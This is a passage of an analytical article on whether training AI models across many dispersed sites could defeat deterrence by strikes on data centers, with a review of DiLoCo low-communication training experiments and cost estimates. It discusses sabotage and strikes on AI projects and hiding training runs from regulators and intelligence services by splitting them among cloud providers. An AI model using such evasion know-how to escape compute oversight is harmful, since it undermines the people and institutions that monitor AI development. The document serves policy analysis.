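# Dispersed AI training as a counter to deterrence by strikes on data centers

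## Why deterrence by strikes assumes a large target

Dispersed training means training one AI model on chips at several sites instead of in a single data center. Companies do this mainly when no one place can supply enough electricity, and startups do it to pool chips that many different people own. It also matters for military strategy. Some strategists expect the United States and China to keep each other from building superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) by threatening to disable the facilities where a rival would train it. Such strike-based deterrence is simplest when the rival's project sits in one enormous complex that everybody can find. If the rival can train the same model in thirty ordinary-looking buildings, the project is much harder to disable, and the threat may be less effective.

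Washington think tanks now discuss such attacks openly. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, recommends a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks. Its author, Jacob Stokes, puts sabotage and cyberattack ahead of missiles and bombs, which he calls the final and most dangerous option, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), from the American Security Project, considers the threat to American data centers, which become more tempting targets for spies, hackers and armed forces as government, banking, transport and healthcare come to depend on AI.

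### What happens in a training run

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for a given input. A training run sets these numbers. Chips run a batch of text or other data through the model, calculate which way to nudge each parameter to reduce the model's errors, apply the nudges, and move on to the next batch. Engineers call the full set of nudges the gradient and each round a step. A frontier run is one at or near the largest scale of its day.

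People measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*. That was a frontier run in 2024 but is modest now. By October 2025, the largest run known to the research institute Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, had used roughly twelve times as many FLOP.

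No single chip could finish such a job in a lifetime, so developers divide it among many. The simplest way to do this is data parallelism. Suppose two groups of chips each hold an identical copy of the model, and the next batch contains 1,000 documents. Each group processes 500 documents and calculates a gradient from them. The groups then exchange gradients, a step called synchronization, and apply the average to both copies, which therefore stay identical. Without synchronization, the developer would end up with two different models, each trained on half the data, instead of one trained on all of it.

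Developers also divide the model itself, giving different chips different layers (pipeline parallelism) or different slices of the same calculation (tensor parallelism). Chips that share a calculation have to exchange intermediate results within every step, so this traffic normally stays inside one data center. Spreading a run over distant sites usually means using data parallelism between the sites and the other forms of parallelism within each one.

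### Bandwidth, latency and the price of distance

How long synchronization takes depends on the link's bandwidth and latency. Bandwidth is the amount of data the link carries per second. Latency is the delay before any data arrives, no matter how little is sent.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives the example of a small model with 560 million parameters and a business internet connection with a bandwidth of 10 gigabits per second and a latency of a tenth of a second. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is about 9 gigabits, so each exchange takes about one second, including latency. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the gradient would be about 6,500 gigabits, and one exchange over the same connection would take nearly eleven minutes. Over a run of a million steps, synchronization alone would take about twenty years. At 60 megabits per second,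 which Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* gives as a typical consumer upload speed, one exchange would take thirty hours.

The main obstacle to training across distant sites over the ordinary internet is limited bandwidth, which a company can increase by laying more fiber or using more of the fiber already in the ground. Spending can do little to reduce latency, because a signal takes about 5 microseconds to travel each kilometer of fiber. Over 1,000 kilometers, though, that delay is only 5 milliseconds each way, which is trivial beside a training step that lasts several seconds.

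The efficiency penalty of dispersed training is the extra compute, time or money it needs compared with training the same model at one site. If each step takes five seconds of calculation and one second of synchronization, and the chips sit idle during synchronization, a run that would take 100 days at one site takes 120. Engineers can reduce the penalty by sending gradients while the next calculation is under way. They can also synchronize less often, but then the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and the developer may need more compute to get an equally good model. Dispersed training can therefore produce a worse model even when it takes no longer, so anyone comparing claims about it needs to check which kind of penalty each figure measures.

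How well the threat of strikes deters a government depends a great deal on how much dispersing its AI training would slow it down. A government that believed a rival might bomb its main AI project would surely accept a 20 percent delay to avoid that. It would be much less willing to run at a tenth of its rival's speed, because then it would lose the race even if no one attacked it.

### Why developers have preferred one campus

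The arithmetic above explains most of the preference. Specialized equipment inside a data center links the chips much faster than any ordinary long-distance connection could, and for most of the history of large language models, developers used one such cluster per training run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) points out that this also made training attractive to regulators, because a single big cluster is easy to detect and only a few organizations own one. The same features are just as useful to someone planning a missile strike.

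Epoch AI's researchers give further reasons to train on a single campus. Each long-distance link is another thing that can fail in the middle of a run. Dispersal also complicates saving the model's state, scheduling the work and recovering from faults. Building in several places means dealing with several sets of permits and several local labor markets. A single campus is also the safer choice if training methods change, because it can run any method that works on scattered sites, as well as methods that need constant heavy communication, which scattered sites cannot run.

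The resulting campuses are so large that they are hard to hide. In October 2025 xAI planned to expand its Colossus data center in Memphis from 350 megawatts to 1.5 gigawatts, and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, was due to grow from 240 megawatts to 1.2 gigawatts. Epoch AI compares these to the world's biggest aluminium smelters, which draw between 1.2 and 1.6 gigawatts.

Limits on electricity supply, however, also give companies a reason to disperse training. Few places on any grid can take on a new load of several gigawatts, and large requests for a grid connection wait for years. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* notes that Google has already trained models across more than one campus. Companies still plan to build several multi-gigawatt sites by 2030. They may therefore disperse training for commercial reasons, even if no military asks them to. They may also stop at a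 handful of giant campuses, which would solve the power problem but leave fairly few targets to strike.

### The threat in the MAIM proposal

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known version of deterrence by strikes. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which echoes the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

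Hendrycks and colleagues consider a state watching a rival race ahead in AI. If the rival builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, the rival may gain a lasting monopoly on power. If it loses control, everyone is in danger, including the watching state. Either way, the watching state has a strong motive to interfere before the project is finished, and it has the means because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. A rival that understands this should expect its bid for dominance to fail and should hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues present this as both a description of where the great powers already stand and a policy for keeping the standoff stable.

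The proposed interference follows an escalation ladder, with steps that range from quiet and limited to open and destructive. The first step is espionage, to learn what the rival is building and where. The second is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers secretly disrupt a training run so that it produces a bad model. Next come open cyberattacks on the systems a data center depends on, such as cooling and power, followed by kinetic attacks, which physically destroy targets with missiles, bombs or similar weapons. The last step is broader hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI.

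In describing MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues write that kinetic attacks are "likely unnecessary," and there is some support for thinking that cheaper methods would do. According to a report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, relatively inexpensive sabotage could put leading AI data centers out of action for months. Still, the threat of a strike matters to the argument even if no one carries it out, because software flaws get patched and insiders get caught. A state that could reliably protect its project from physical attack would have only lesser measures to worry about, and it might hope to outlast those.

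So the paper has to show that data centers can't be physically protected. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that above-ground data centers have no defense at present against hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver on the way. A state could bury its data center, but they estimate that construction would take three to five times as long, and rivals could interfere throughout. Secrecy does not help much either. They remark that a desert compound for a government-run AI project modeled on the Manhattan Project would be "easily observed by satellite."

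Each of these points concerns one very large facility. The missile has a single place to hit, the burial estimate is for a single excavation, and the satellite has to detect a single compound. Hendrycks and colleagues briefly mention a far future in which AI development needs less centralization, but they do not work through what a state could do now to decentralize. This omission matters because burial multiplies construction time by three to five. If dispersal added only a modest fraction to training time, it would delay a state far less than burial, which they consider and reject, even allowing for the difference between construction time and training time.

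Even without deliberate dispersal, an attacker who wanted to stop a country's AI training, rather than a single run, would have to hit more than one site. A state that lost its leading campus could give its leading developer chips from other sites. The essay *Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, which models strikes on national computing power, assumes that an attacker would need to hit roughly a few dozen sites to destroy most of a rival's compute.

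### Denial and punishment

How much dispersal matters depends on what kind of deterrence a state is attempting. Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which persuades an opponent that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which persuades the opponent that the consequences will be too severe even if the project succeeds. A 2021 Atlantic Council brief illustrates the difference with the political scientist John Mearsheimer's account of conventional war, in which punishment often means threatening an enemy's population and industry, while denial means convincing the enemy that it will not reach its goals on the battlefield.

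Most steps on the MAIM ladder are denial, meaning they aim to make the project itself fail. They include spoiling a training run, cutting a data center's power and destroying its chips. Only the broader hostilities at the top are punishment. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this distinction explicitly and expresses doubt that denial can work. MIRI favors an international halt to advanced AI development, so it objects that MAIM would stop too little.

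MIRI argues that sabotage would slow a project without stopping it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if somebody corrupts it. Attacks on hardware may reach only part of it. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected about 11 percent of the machines it could have affected. Chips of different types, under different operators, at different sites would be even harder to cover, and conventional weapons face the same problem. A state that believed world dominance was at stake would be unlikely to give up because of a delay, though MIRI grants that a high enough chance of losing a huge investment might deter cautious leaders. The argument rests on analogy and a few tabletop exercises, a sample MIRI concedes is small, so it shows only that MAIM faces a difficulty.

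Suppose a training run needs 100 days and an attack comes on day 50. If all the chips are at one site and the attack destroys it, the developer may well have a saved copy of the model elsewhere, but has no chips to continue training it. Suppose instead that the same chips are split equally among ten sites and the attack destroys three. Under data parallelism, each surviving site already has a complete copy of the model. If the seven remaining sites can continue immediately at full efficiency, they finish the second half of the run in about 71 days instead of 50, a delay of about three weeks. To do serious harm, the attacker must destroy most of the sites or hit something they all depend on.

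Dispersal does little against deterrence by punishment, because a state can threaten its rival's ports or power grid without knowing where the rival keeps its chips. If dispersal did defeat deterrence by denial, a determined opponent might rely more on punishment, which MIRI regards as the more dangerous of the two because it risks a wider war.

### Four ways to spread the work

Dispersal can take several forms, which pose different problems for an attacker. Any of the physical arrangements below can use low-communication training, which cuts the traffic between sites either by synchronizing rarely, as in the technique called DiLoCo, or by compressing what the sites send. Kryś and colleagues report that such methods often reduce the required synchronization by a factor of as much as 500, enough in principle to make typical internet speeds usable.

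A company can split a training run between its own large campuses and connect them with dedicated fiber. Kryś and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as models trained in more than one data center, though the distances between the buildings are not public. Multi-campus training is technically the easiest way to disperse a run, because the sites are few, well equipped and under one management. But each campus is still easy to find, so an attacker would only need more missiles.

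Renting cloud capacity helps conceal a training run as well as spread it across many sites. A developer could split the run into smaller jobs and place them with different cloud providers, so that no provider would see the whole. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring and discuss it as a way around regulations that apply only above a certain amount of training compute. It might also hide a run from a foreign intelligence service. Kryś and colleagues think investigators might spot the pattern in the data flowing between the rented machines, but only if the providers shared information. They are unsure how likely anyone is to try compute structuring.

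The last option is a large number of mid-sized facilities, each too small to stand out among the thousands of ordinary data centers that serve banks, hospitals and websites. Some would sit in or near cities, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure far from population centers. Basic figures are also scarcest for this option, and Kryś and colleagues ask for a precise estimate of how much computing power small and medium clusters could pool.

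Kryś and colleagues call a training run "distributed" if one organization coordinates it, and "decentralised" if it runs on computers that volunteers or other contributors provide, with nobody in overall charge. Popular writing uses the terms interchangeably. Much of the publicity has gone to training over the internet by loose communities, but a government that wanted to protect a secret project would have little use for strangers' computers and would want many sites under one command.

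### Three separate questions

Debates about dispersal tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

The penalty for spreading a frontier training run across sites depends on engineering and on the kind of training. The examples above concern pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge fixed collection of data and every step waits for synchronization. Epoch AI's researchers treat pretraining as the worst case for dispersal. A growing share of compute goes to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training favors what worked. Thousands of attempts can run separately, so distance matters less. The most worrying activity may need even less communication. Hendrycks has suggested treating fully automated AI research by thousands of AIs as a red line, and those AIs would not obviously need to run in one building.

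A project that can train across many sites may still not survive an attack. The sites may fail together if they share a fiber route, a power supplier or control software, and an enemy can target each site it finds. Survival also depends on the attacker's stock of weapons and willingness to keep firing, which a training experiment cannot measure.

Whether deterrence would then fail depends on what governments believe and fear. Leaders might still judge the risk too great even if their project could in theory survive a strike, and so be deterred. Deterrence could also fail against a single undefended campus if its owner doubted that anyone would dare to strike it. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and other critics reject MAIM for reasons beyond the location of chips, and AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* answers some of their objections.

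## Controlled experiments on training with less communication

Researchers can estimate how much compute dispersed training wastes by training the same model twice, once with the chips synchronizing at every step and once with far less communication, and checking which version better predicts text that neither has seen. Google's researchers have published a series of such experiments since 2023, all using DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) or a method derived from it. The experiments mainly measure the efficiency lost to a worse model rather than to waiting on slow connections.

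### How DiLoCo works

Suppose a developer has M sites, each with its own copy of the model, or replica, and its own share of the training data. Instead of synchronizing after every step, the sites communicate only once every H steps, in rounds that go like this:

1. Every site starts with the same shared parameters.
2. Each site takes H training steps on its own data without contacting the others. These are the inner steps.
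3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, and sends the difference.
4. An outer optimizer averages the differences and uses the average to update the shared parameters, which every site then copies for the next round.

An optimizer is a rule for turning gradients into changes in the parameters. Inside each site, DiLoCo uses AdamW, the most common optimizer for language models. Between sites, it treats the averaged difference as though that were a gradient too. Let θ be the shared parameters at the start of a round, and θₘ the parameters of site m after its H steps. The averaged difference, or outer gradient, is

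Δ = (1/M) · Σₘ (θ − θₘ)

and the simplest outer optimizer would replace θ with θ − ηΔ, where η is a number called the outer learning rate.

For example, suppose one parameter starts the round at 1.00, and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.80. The differences are 0.10 and 0.20, so Δ is 0.15. If η is 1, the new shared value is 0.85, which is the average of the two sites' values. If η is 0.7, the parameter moves less, to 0.895.

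DiLoCo also adds momentum, which lets changes that point the same way in round after round build up. The outer optimizer keeps a running total v, and in each round it calculates

v′ = μv + Δ

θ′ = θ − η(Δ + μv′)

where μ controls how slowly the influence of old rounds fades. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, compared several outer optimizers and got the best results from this one (Nesterov momentum), with η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9. Plain averaging performed poorly.

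Each site sends one number per parameter, as it would with an ordinary gradient, but there are H times fewer exchanges, so total traffic falls by a factor of H. For Llama 3.1 405B, each exchange takes eleven minutes over a 10-gigabit connection. If a training step takes 30 seconds, synchronizing after every step would make the run more than twenty times as long. With H = 500, the chips work for about four hours between exchanges, and the exchanges add only about 4 percent to the training time.

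Communicating less lets the copies drift apart. When two sites calculate gradients from the same parameters, they get two estimates of the same quantity, and the average is a better estimate than either. After 500 steps alone, though, each site has calculated nearly all its gradients from parameters that the other site never had. Averaging two sets of parameters that each work well can produce a set that works worse. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, point out that the outer gradient is generally not the gradient of any function, so theory only partly supports treating it as one, and the case for DiLoCo rests on experiments.

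### The original experiment

Douillard and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used models with 60 to 400 million parameters, tiny even for 2023. For the main experiment, they trained a 150-million-parameter model in the normal way for 24,000 steps, copied it to eight workers (groups of chips standing in for sites), and trained the copies for another 64,000 steps with H = 500. They deliberately gave each worker a different kind of text, which should make the copies drift further apart.

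The researchers scored the models by perplexity, where lower is better. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each point in a text.

| Training method | Compute | Time | Synchronization | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1× | 1× | None | 16.23 |
| Data parallelism, batch eight times larger | 8× | 1× | Every step | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, eight workers | 8× | 1× | Every 500 steps | 15.02 |
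| One worker, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | None | 14.72 |

DiLoCo became famous for beating data parallelism with the same compute and one five-hundredth of the communication. But spending the same compute on one worker, one step after another, produced a better model, although it took eight times as long. Douillard and colleagues list this as a limitation and accept that DiLoCo uses compute and data less efficiently.

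The data-parallel baseline was probably also weak. The researchers made its batches eight times larger to keep eight workers busy. Charles and colleagues later tuned the batch size separately for each method and found that ordinary data parallelism gets worse quickly when batches are too large, while DiLoCo is hardly affected. Some of DiLoCo's lead in 2023 may therefore have come from a batch size that suited it better.

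Other tests in the same paper gave better results for infrequent communication than for large numbers of sites. Raising H from 50 to 1,000 cut traffic twentyfold and raised perplexity by only 2.9 percent. Adding workers helped up to a point, because each one brought its own compute. But going from 8 workers to 64 improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96, despite using eight times as much compute. If the same happens with large models, a government that hid a project in dozens of places could waste most of its compute.

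### When DiLoCo beats ordinary training

Charles and colleagues, also at Google, ran a larger and fairer comparison. They held the total compute and data fixed, so with eight replicas, each got an eighth of every batch. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with M set to 1, 2, 4 or 8 and H set to 30, and tuned the learning rate and batch size for each combination. Each model trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make good use of a fixed compute budget.

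The purpose was to find scaling laws, formulas that predict how good a model will be from its size and the way it is trained. To check the formulas, the researchers used them to choose settings for models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, and then trained those models with up to four replicas. The measure here is evaluation loss, the natural logarithm of perplexity, so lower is again better. These are the results for five of the nine sizes:

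| Parameters | Data parallelism | DiLoCo, M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 4 | M = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | 2.219 | 2.220 | 2.230 | Not tested |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | Not tested |

Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo can beat data parallelism with the same number of tokens. It did so with one replica at every size tested, and with two replicas from 2.4 billion parameters upward. But a run with one replica is ordinary training at one site, not dispersed training, and its advantage comes from an extra momentum update every 30 steps. With two replicas and a large enough model, the benefit of that update slightly outweighs the harm from drift. With four or eight replicas, DiLoCo did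 worse than data parallelism at every size.

The gap shrinks as models grow. With eight replicas, loss was 3.9 percent higher than with data parallelism at 35 million parameters and 1.1 percent higher at 2.4 billion. Extending the fitted curves suggests that four replicas would reach a lower loss than data parallelism at around 4 billion parameters, and eight replicas at around 10 billion. But when larger models were trained, four replicas were still slightly behind at 4 billion, and the gap was no smaller at 10 billion. Those models used predicted settings rather than tuned ones, so better tuning might close the gap. So far, the claim that dispersal does not raise loss at large scale has support only for two sites.

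Epoch AI interprets the same results much less favorably, and says that going from one node to eight is like cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. This is consistent with the Google researchers' claim that DiLoCo wins, because the baselines differ. Epoch AI compares eight replicas with DiLoCo at M = 1, the best column in the table, while the Google researchers compare one or two replicas with ordinary data parallelism. Epoch AI's baseline is arguably the right one for judging dispersal. A developer with a single campus could also use the extra momentum update, so that benefit is not an advantage of having many sites.

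Epoch AI does not show how it converts loss into compute, but the scaling laws allow a rough check. Charles and colleagues found that with eight replicas, loss falls roughly in proportion to N^−0.1018, where N is the number of parameters. At 2.4 billion parameters, loss was about 1.5 percent higher with eight replicas than with one. By that formula, a developer could close the gap with a model about 15 percent larger. Since the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, compute would increase by a factor of 1.15 × 1.15, or about 1.3.

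The same calculation gives a penalty of 2.2 times at 35 million parameters and 1.5 times at 550 million, so Epoch AI's figure is reasonable for the middle of the tested range and a bit pessimistic for the top. Compared with data parallelism instead, eight replicas at 2.4 billion parameters use about 1.2 times the compute.

### From eight sites to 23, and to 10,000

Eight sites may be too few to survive a determined attack. Nobody planning a larger network can read its penalty off these tables, but they can extrapolate. Suppose the penalty follows a power law, so that M sites need M^k times the compute of one site. If eight sites need 1.5 times the compute, then

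k = ln 1.5 / ln 8 ≈ 0.195

and the penalty for 23 sites, the number in one published engineering plan, is 23^0.195, or about 1.8. For 10,000 sites it is about 6. Epoch AI gives the figure for 10,000 and itself describes the extrapolation as naive.

These estimates extrapolate beyond the tested range, and small changes in the starting point greatly change the result. Charles and colleagues also fitted a single formula to all their model sizes (N) and replica counts (M), in which loss is proportional to N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116. Converting that to compute gives a somewhat higher penalty, while using only the 2.4-billion-parameter models gives a lower one.

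| Source of the starting figure | 8 sites | 23 sites | 10,000 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses at 2.4 billion parameters | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 | 1.8 | 6.0 |
| Single formula for all sizes | 1.6 | 2.1 | 8.8 |

By every method of calculation, training across 23 sites would take 1.5 to 2.1 times as long as training on one campus with the same number of chips, so a 100-day run would take 150 to 210 days. That is much worse than the 20 percent delay a threatened government would surely accept, but far less than the tenfold slowdown that would make dispersal pointless. A government could also keep to the original schedule by buying 50 to 110 percent more chips.

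The figures for 10,000 sites are much less reliable. In the scaling laws, the best total batch size grows only with about the cube root of the number of replicas. From one site to 10,000 it would grow about 23-fold, so each site's share of a batch would shrink more than 400-fold. At some point a site would have too little work in each step to keep its chips busy, and a simple power law cannot reflect that.

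The 1.5 comes from experiments with H = 30, and developers with slow connections would want to synchronize far less often. Charles and colleagues tried values up to 300 and found that loss rises with H, except that H = 1 did worst. The rise is smaller for larger models, which suggests that a frontier model could be trained with long intervals between synchronizations. But the penalties for many sites and for long intervals may add up, and a developer of a 23-site network would face both.

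### Sending less at each synchronization

Even with a large H, the original DiLoCo uses bandwidth inefficiently. The link between two sites sits idle for hours, then carries an update for the whole model at once while the chips wait. Charles and colleagues simulated training Llama 3.1 405B and calculated the bandwidth needed to keep the chips computing 95 percent of the time. Data parallelism needed 324 gigabits per second, and DiLoCo with H = 300 needed about 13. The saving is 24-fold rather than 300-fold because DiLoCo sends so much of its traffic in one burst.

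*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) made three changes to fix this. The first was to split the model into fragments of three layers each and synchronize each fragment on its own schedule. With two fragments and H = 100, one synchronizes at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. Total traffic stays the same, but the largest burst shrinks, by a factor of eight for a model with 24 layers. In a test with one billion parameters and H = 30, this did not raise the loss, which was 2.48, against 2.49 for both the original DiLoCo and data parallelism.

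The researchers also let the sites keep training while a fragment is in transit and merge it when it arrives a few steps later. This overlap keeps the chips from sitting idle when a link is slow, though it does not reduce traffic. Loss rose by less than 0.2 percent when fragments arrived up to ten steps late. Allowing delays of more than five steps added little speed, so the researchers recommend five as the limit.

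Their remaining change was quantization, which means writing each number with fewer bits. Instead of 32 bits, a site sends four, one for the sign of the change and three for its approximate size. This cuts traffic eightfold. The receiving sites still do their sums with 32 bits so that rounding errors don't accumulate. Douillard and colleagues detected no loss of quality in models with up to a billion parameters. Other researchers have tried sending a single bit per number, but Epoch AI notes that they have yet to show it works at scale.

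A site can also shrink its updates by sparsification, which means sending only some of the numbers, either the largest changes or a random selection. Sending a quarter of them cuts traffic almost fourfold, with the shortfall due to the extra data needed to show which parameters the numbers belong to. Douillard and colleagues found that replacing some values with zero did significantly more damage than lowering the precision of all of them, and that random selection was the worst.

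Error feedback is meant to repair that damage. Each site keeps a record of whatever it left out and adds it to the next update. Suppose a site sends a change only when it reaches 0.10, and one parameter keeps changing by 0.04 per round. The site would never send these changes without error feedback, but with it, the site stores 0.04 after one round and 0.08 after two, then sends 0.12 after three, so the other sites receive the changes late.

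Epoch AI estimates that sending only a quarter of the values in each update, at four bits each, would take an eighth of the bandwidth of the eight-bit updates used to train INTELLECT-1 over the internet. It calls the loss of quality from such methods modest in practice, but it offers no controlled measurement of sparsification with error feedback. It also warns that developers have not yet tried many of these techniques together or at scale. The further savings from sparsification are therefore more speculative than those from quantization, which has good experimental support.

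To test their three changes together, Douillard and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens, with H = 100 and four-bit updates. Data parallelism exchanged 4,418 terabytes and Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11, a 400-fold reduction. Synchronizing less often accounts for a factor of 100 and compression for a factor of four. Both models finished with a loss of 2.45. On three standard question sets, the Streaming DiLoCo model did slightly better on two and about two percentage points worse on the third.

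Streaming DiLoCo greatly shortens training when the connection is slow. The researchers estimate that over a link of 1 gigabit per second, this run would take 1,097 hours with data parallelism and fewer than nine with Streaming DiLoCo. Even with unlimited bandwidth, the run would take nearly seven hours. Larger models can need less bandwidth, because calculation grows faster than communication as a model grows, which leaves more time to send each fragment. In the researchers' simulations, links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second kept the chips busy 95 percent of the time for models of 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters.

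However, most of these experiments used only two replicas. They show that two sites can produce a good model with very little communication, but they provide almost no evidence about how large the penalty is for adding more sites, which Douillard and colleagues call the most pressing question for future work. The 400-fold saving and the 1.5-fold penalty come from different sets of experiments, so an eight-site project would not necessarily get exactly both.

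### Training that continues when sites drop out

Saving bandwidth makes dispersal practical, but it doesn't make a run hard to stop. In DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo, the sites normally wait for one another at each synchronization, so if one stops responding, the rest may sit idle until somebody intervenes.

The 2023 paper contains two early tests of what happens if the sites do not wait. In one, Douillard and colleagues randomly discarded half of all updates. A worker whose update was discarded continued training from its own parameters until the next round. Final perplexity was only 2.1 percent worse than with perfect communication.

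In the other test, the researchers changed the number of workers partway through training. A run that began with eight workers and continued with four did about as well as one that began with four and continued with eight. Quality depended on the total compute and hardly on when it was available. Of these experiments, this one probably comes closest to a strike that permanently destroys half the sites. On this evidence, the remaining sites could continue training from where they were. However, the models were very small, and the researchers knew in advance when workers would drop out.

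*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) redesigned the method to handle such losses. Each site, now called a learner, trains without waiting for the others and reports its progress after every step to a central program called the syncer. When a fragment is due for synchronization, the syncer waits for a minimum number of learners, which can be as few as one, to report. It then allows a short grace period for others to join, collects the fragment from the learners that have reported, merges the copies and sends out the result. A learner that has been away for long copies the current state from another learner and resumes work.

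Since learners run at different speeds, the syncer does not count them equally. It weights each one by

(tokens processed) × (tokens processed ÷ steps taken)

counted since that learner's last update. A learner therefore has more influence if it has processed more text, and if it has done so in fewer steps.

The grace period matters a lot. The researchers ran eight learners on two generations of Google's own chips, with the slowest learners 18 percent behind the fastest, and added some random variation in speed. When the syncer waited for only one learner instead of all eight, the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. With the grace period it recovered to 37.0, and the chips still never stood idle. So a run can go ahead without stragglers, but it won't produce a good model if it leaves out most of its sites most of the time.

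To test resilience, the researchers simulated a system of 1.2 million chips in which each chip fails about once a year, so that one fails every 26 seconds. They measured goodput, the share of the available chip time that goes into useful training. Goodput was 88 percent with eight learners and 58 percent with elastic data parallelism, which drops the failed chips and pauses briefly to reorganize the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the work, compares the 88 percent with 27 percent, the figure for data parallelism without elasticity, but 58 percent is the fairer comparison.

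The failures had little effect on quality. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, averaged 69.8 on text tasks under simulated failures, against 70.1 for data parallelism without failures. Mixture-of-experts models, which are common at the frontier, use only a few of their many sub-networks to process each token. One with 2.8 billion active parameters scored 68.4 in both setups.

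Without failures, eight learners roughly matched data parallelism in average scores on question sets, at sizes up to 9 billion parameters. The newer method does merge updates in a better way, but these scores don't establish that the 1.5-fold penalty has gone away. In the scaling study, eight replicas had a loss only 1 percent higher than data parallelism, and noise in the scores could easily hide a difference that small. These models are also far from the frontier. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the 5-billion-parameter run took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/16,000 of the total for Grok 4.

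The best evidence that training with less communication works over real distances is a run described by Douillard, in which Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. The sites were connected at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing links between data centers can often supply, and training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. Douillard doesn't give a token count, so we can't easily tell how demanding the run was. In a simulation with eight data centers, the required bandwidth was 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for data parallelism.

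New sites can also join a run already under way. The researchers started a run with four learners, added four more for part of it, and finished in 75 percent of the original time, with no loss of quality. They had spare commercial capacity in mind, but a government with chips in reserve could use the same procedure to replace sites it had lost.

The 88 percent goodput in Google's simulation doesn't show how many sites a project could lose to missile strikes and still keep training. Google's engineers were trying to cope with faulty hardware, so they simulated chips that fail at random, independently of one another, and later come back into service. An attacker would choose which sites to hit, might hit several within minutes, and would destroy the chips permanently. A strike might also cut the fiber between surviving sites.

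The syncer is the most obvious weak point. It runs on ordinary processors rather than AI chips, and the researchers placed it on especially reliable machines and assumed it would keep running. A developer who dispersed the chips but kept the syncer at one site would still leave the project with a single target. The developer could probably keep spare copies at several sites, since the syncer needs far less computing power than a learner. Using Streaming DiLoCo also seems feasible. Its sites exchange updates directly, without a central server, but it has to wait for all of them. None of the experiments tested how quickly training could recover if the syncer were destroyed in the middle of a run.

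## An engineering estimate for one run across 23 sites

A developer with fast enough links between its sites can avoid the penalties of DiLoCo by synchronizing at every step, as it would on one campus. The model is just as good, and the developer loses only the time its chips spend waiting for the network. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that this waiting would lengthen a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States by at most 5 percent, and that the network would add less than 1 percent to the cost of building the data centers.

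Nobody has tried dispersed training on this scale, although Nvidia has trained one model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. The estimate comes from equipment specifications, list prices and one scaling law.

### Spare power for 3.7 million chips

Epoch AI looked for gas-fired power plants that stand idle for much of the year. The Rock Springs plant in Maryland, for example, has nearly 800 megawatts to spare, because it runs only when local demand peaks and generates about 2 percent of what it could. Twenty-three such plants, from Illinois to Georgia, have 10,031 megawatts to spare between them. In the estimate, a data center is built near each plant, and 4,800 kilometers of fiber connects the data centers in a ring.

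A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips draws 132 kilowatts, or about 196 once cooling and other overheads are included. Ten gigawatts can therefore supply about 51,000 racks, or 3.7 million chips. Each rack can perform 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations per second at its peak, and Epoch AI assumes that training achieves 30 percent of that, as past runs have. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the chips would perform

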